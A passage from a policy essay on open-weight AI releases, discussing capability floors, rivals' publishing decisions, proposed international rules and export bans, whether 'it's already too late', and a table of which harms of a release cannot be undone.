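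A developer with close rivals can delay a rise in the floor by only a few months. That delay may be valuable, since governments can use it to prepare. But everyone will end up with the ability permanently whatever this developer decides, so the permanence is no longer a reason for it to hold back. Likewise, OpenAI could describe gpt-oss's contribution as small because similar open models had just come out.

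The argument applies fully to a developer well ahead of the others, because its release would make the ability available to everyone years early.

The argument also works for a rule that binds every developer, because such a rule changes what rivals do. Recent events in China suggest that rivals don't always publish. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reported that Alibaba had launched the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI had reduced the cyberattack abilities of new models. Both changes followed a government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. An American company that publishes its weights because Chinese companies will publish theirs anyway should now be less sure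 that they will. So far, the changes mainly concern cyberattacks, and the export ban is only a draft.

Such a rule need not ban open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but says open models should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American developers limited protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after those models passed independent risk evaluations. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Under a strict version of any of these rules, a model that failed its evaluation would stay closed, no matter who made it.

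The rule would also have to be international, because a single developer outside it could raise the floor for everyone. Nageswaran wants a global agreement and compares it to the treaty banning biological weapons and to rival powers' joint control of nuclear material. Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China may be possible, since China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons. American and Chinese experts discuss whether their countries could coordinate against misuse by non-state groups in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, essays from a dialogue that began in 2019.

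Even an international rule might work only for a while. Toner points out that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls quickly, often from a world-class cluster to a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years, so the rule has to cover more and more people. She imagines nuclear technology improving until a bomb needed only the traces of uranium in ordinary soil, and inspectors had to watch anyone with enough land. Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions to gain a few months at most and to become more intrusive as governments try to maintain them. They may be too pessimistic about a rule that China also followed, since they assume that capable open models keep appearing. But even that rule would only delay the rise in the floor, so governments would need to use the time to strengthen physical controls.

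### Is it too late?

Nageswaran raises an objection to his own proposal: any rule might seem pointless because capable open models are already on computers around the world. He accepts that those models have permanently removed part of the barrier, but he replies that each new capable model lowers what is left.

This reply depends on the difference between lowering the floor and stopping it from rising. No law can lower the floor by recalling published weights. But suppose the best open model scores 60 on a dangerous task and the next one would score 70. A rule that keeps the next one closed would prevent most of that increase, though perhaps not all of it, because people could find ways to raise the old model's score to, say, 63.

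"It's already too late" is therefore a good objection to anyone who promises to remove dangerous models from the internet, but it has little bearing on whether to publish the next one. It would be a better objection if existing open models could already take a beginner through the whole task. Keeping the next model closed would then do little to prevent that task, although it could still help prevent harder ones, such as designing new weapons.

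In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that there is no need to fight for a rule in advance, because the public would much rather react to disasters than prepare for them. He would save the political effort for threats that give no warning, such as AI systems taking over, and he expects biological misuse to give some. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. Alexander writes that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so someone's anthrax letters might kill two people instead of one. He expects the government to panic at that point and ban everything.

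Such a ban could stop new releases from raising the floor but could not lower it, because the model that helped the attacker would remain available, as would every other model published by then. People could also keep finding better ways to use those models. Alexander's approach is safe only if the first small disaster comes while physical controls can still cope with all of them, including any later improvements.

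Alexander acknowledges the main weakness, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempted attack between the twofold and the thousandfold increase. If this interval lasts a year and attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, the chance of no attempt, and therefore no warning, is about 61%. Alexander thinks AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. With two a year, the chance of no warning falls to about 14%. Both rates are invented, and an attempt would be a warning only if investigators discovered that AI had helped.

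Alexander also expects hacking to alarm governments before biology does. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. A month later, a White House official still described the administration's policy as strong support for open weights. A bigger attack might change that policy, but the new rules might deal only with hacking and leave models that help with biology free to spread.

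### The combination the argument requires

| What cannot be undone | Is it permanent? | Does it strain physical controls? | Would withholding this release avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts | Yes, but they were permanent before the release | No, the controls already assume that attackers have them | No |
| Unpublished facts | Yes | Sometimes, for example if screening software doesn't recognise a new threat | Yes, but leaving them out of the training data may be enough |
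| The reusable tool | Yes, for anyone with a copy and suitable hardware | Yes, and more so if people find better ways to use it | Only if attackers can't get a similar tool elsewhere |
| The capability floor | Yes, nobody can lower it by recalling weights | Yes, because anyone anywhere may have the ability | For one developer, until a rival publishes; under a rule for all, while the rule holds |

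The argument needs both the tool and the floor. If only a few known people had the tool, governments could concentrate on them. If everyone had only a fixed set of facts, officials could design controls around those facts without having to keep tightening them as people found new uses for a model. A release is a one-way bet in the full sense when it gives everyone a more dangerous tool than they could otherwise get, nobody else is about to publish a similar one, and physical controls can't catch up before someone uses it.

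When several developers are close together, few individual releases are likely to meet all of these conditions. A government considering a rule for all those developers faces the one-way bet more often, because it can't assume that another developer will publish anyway.
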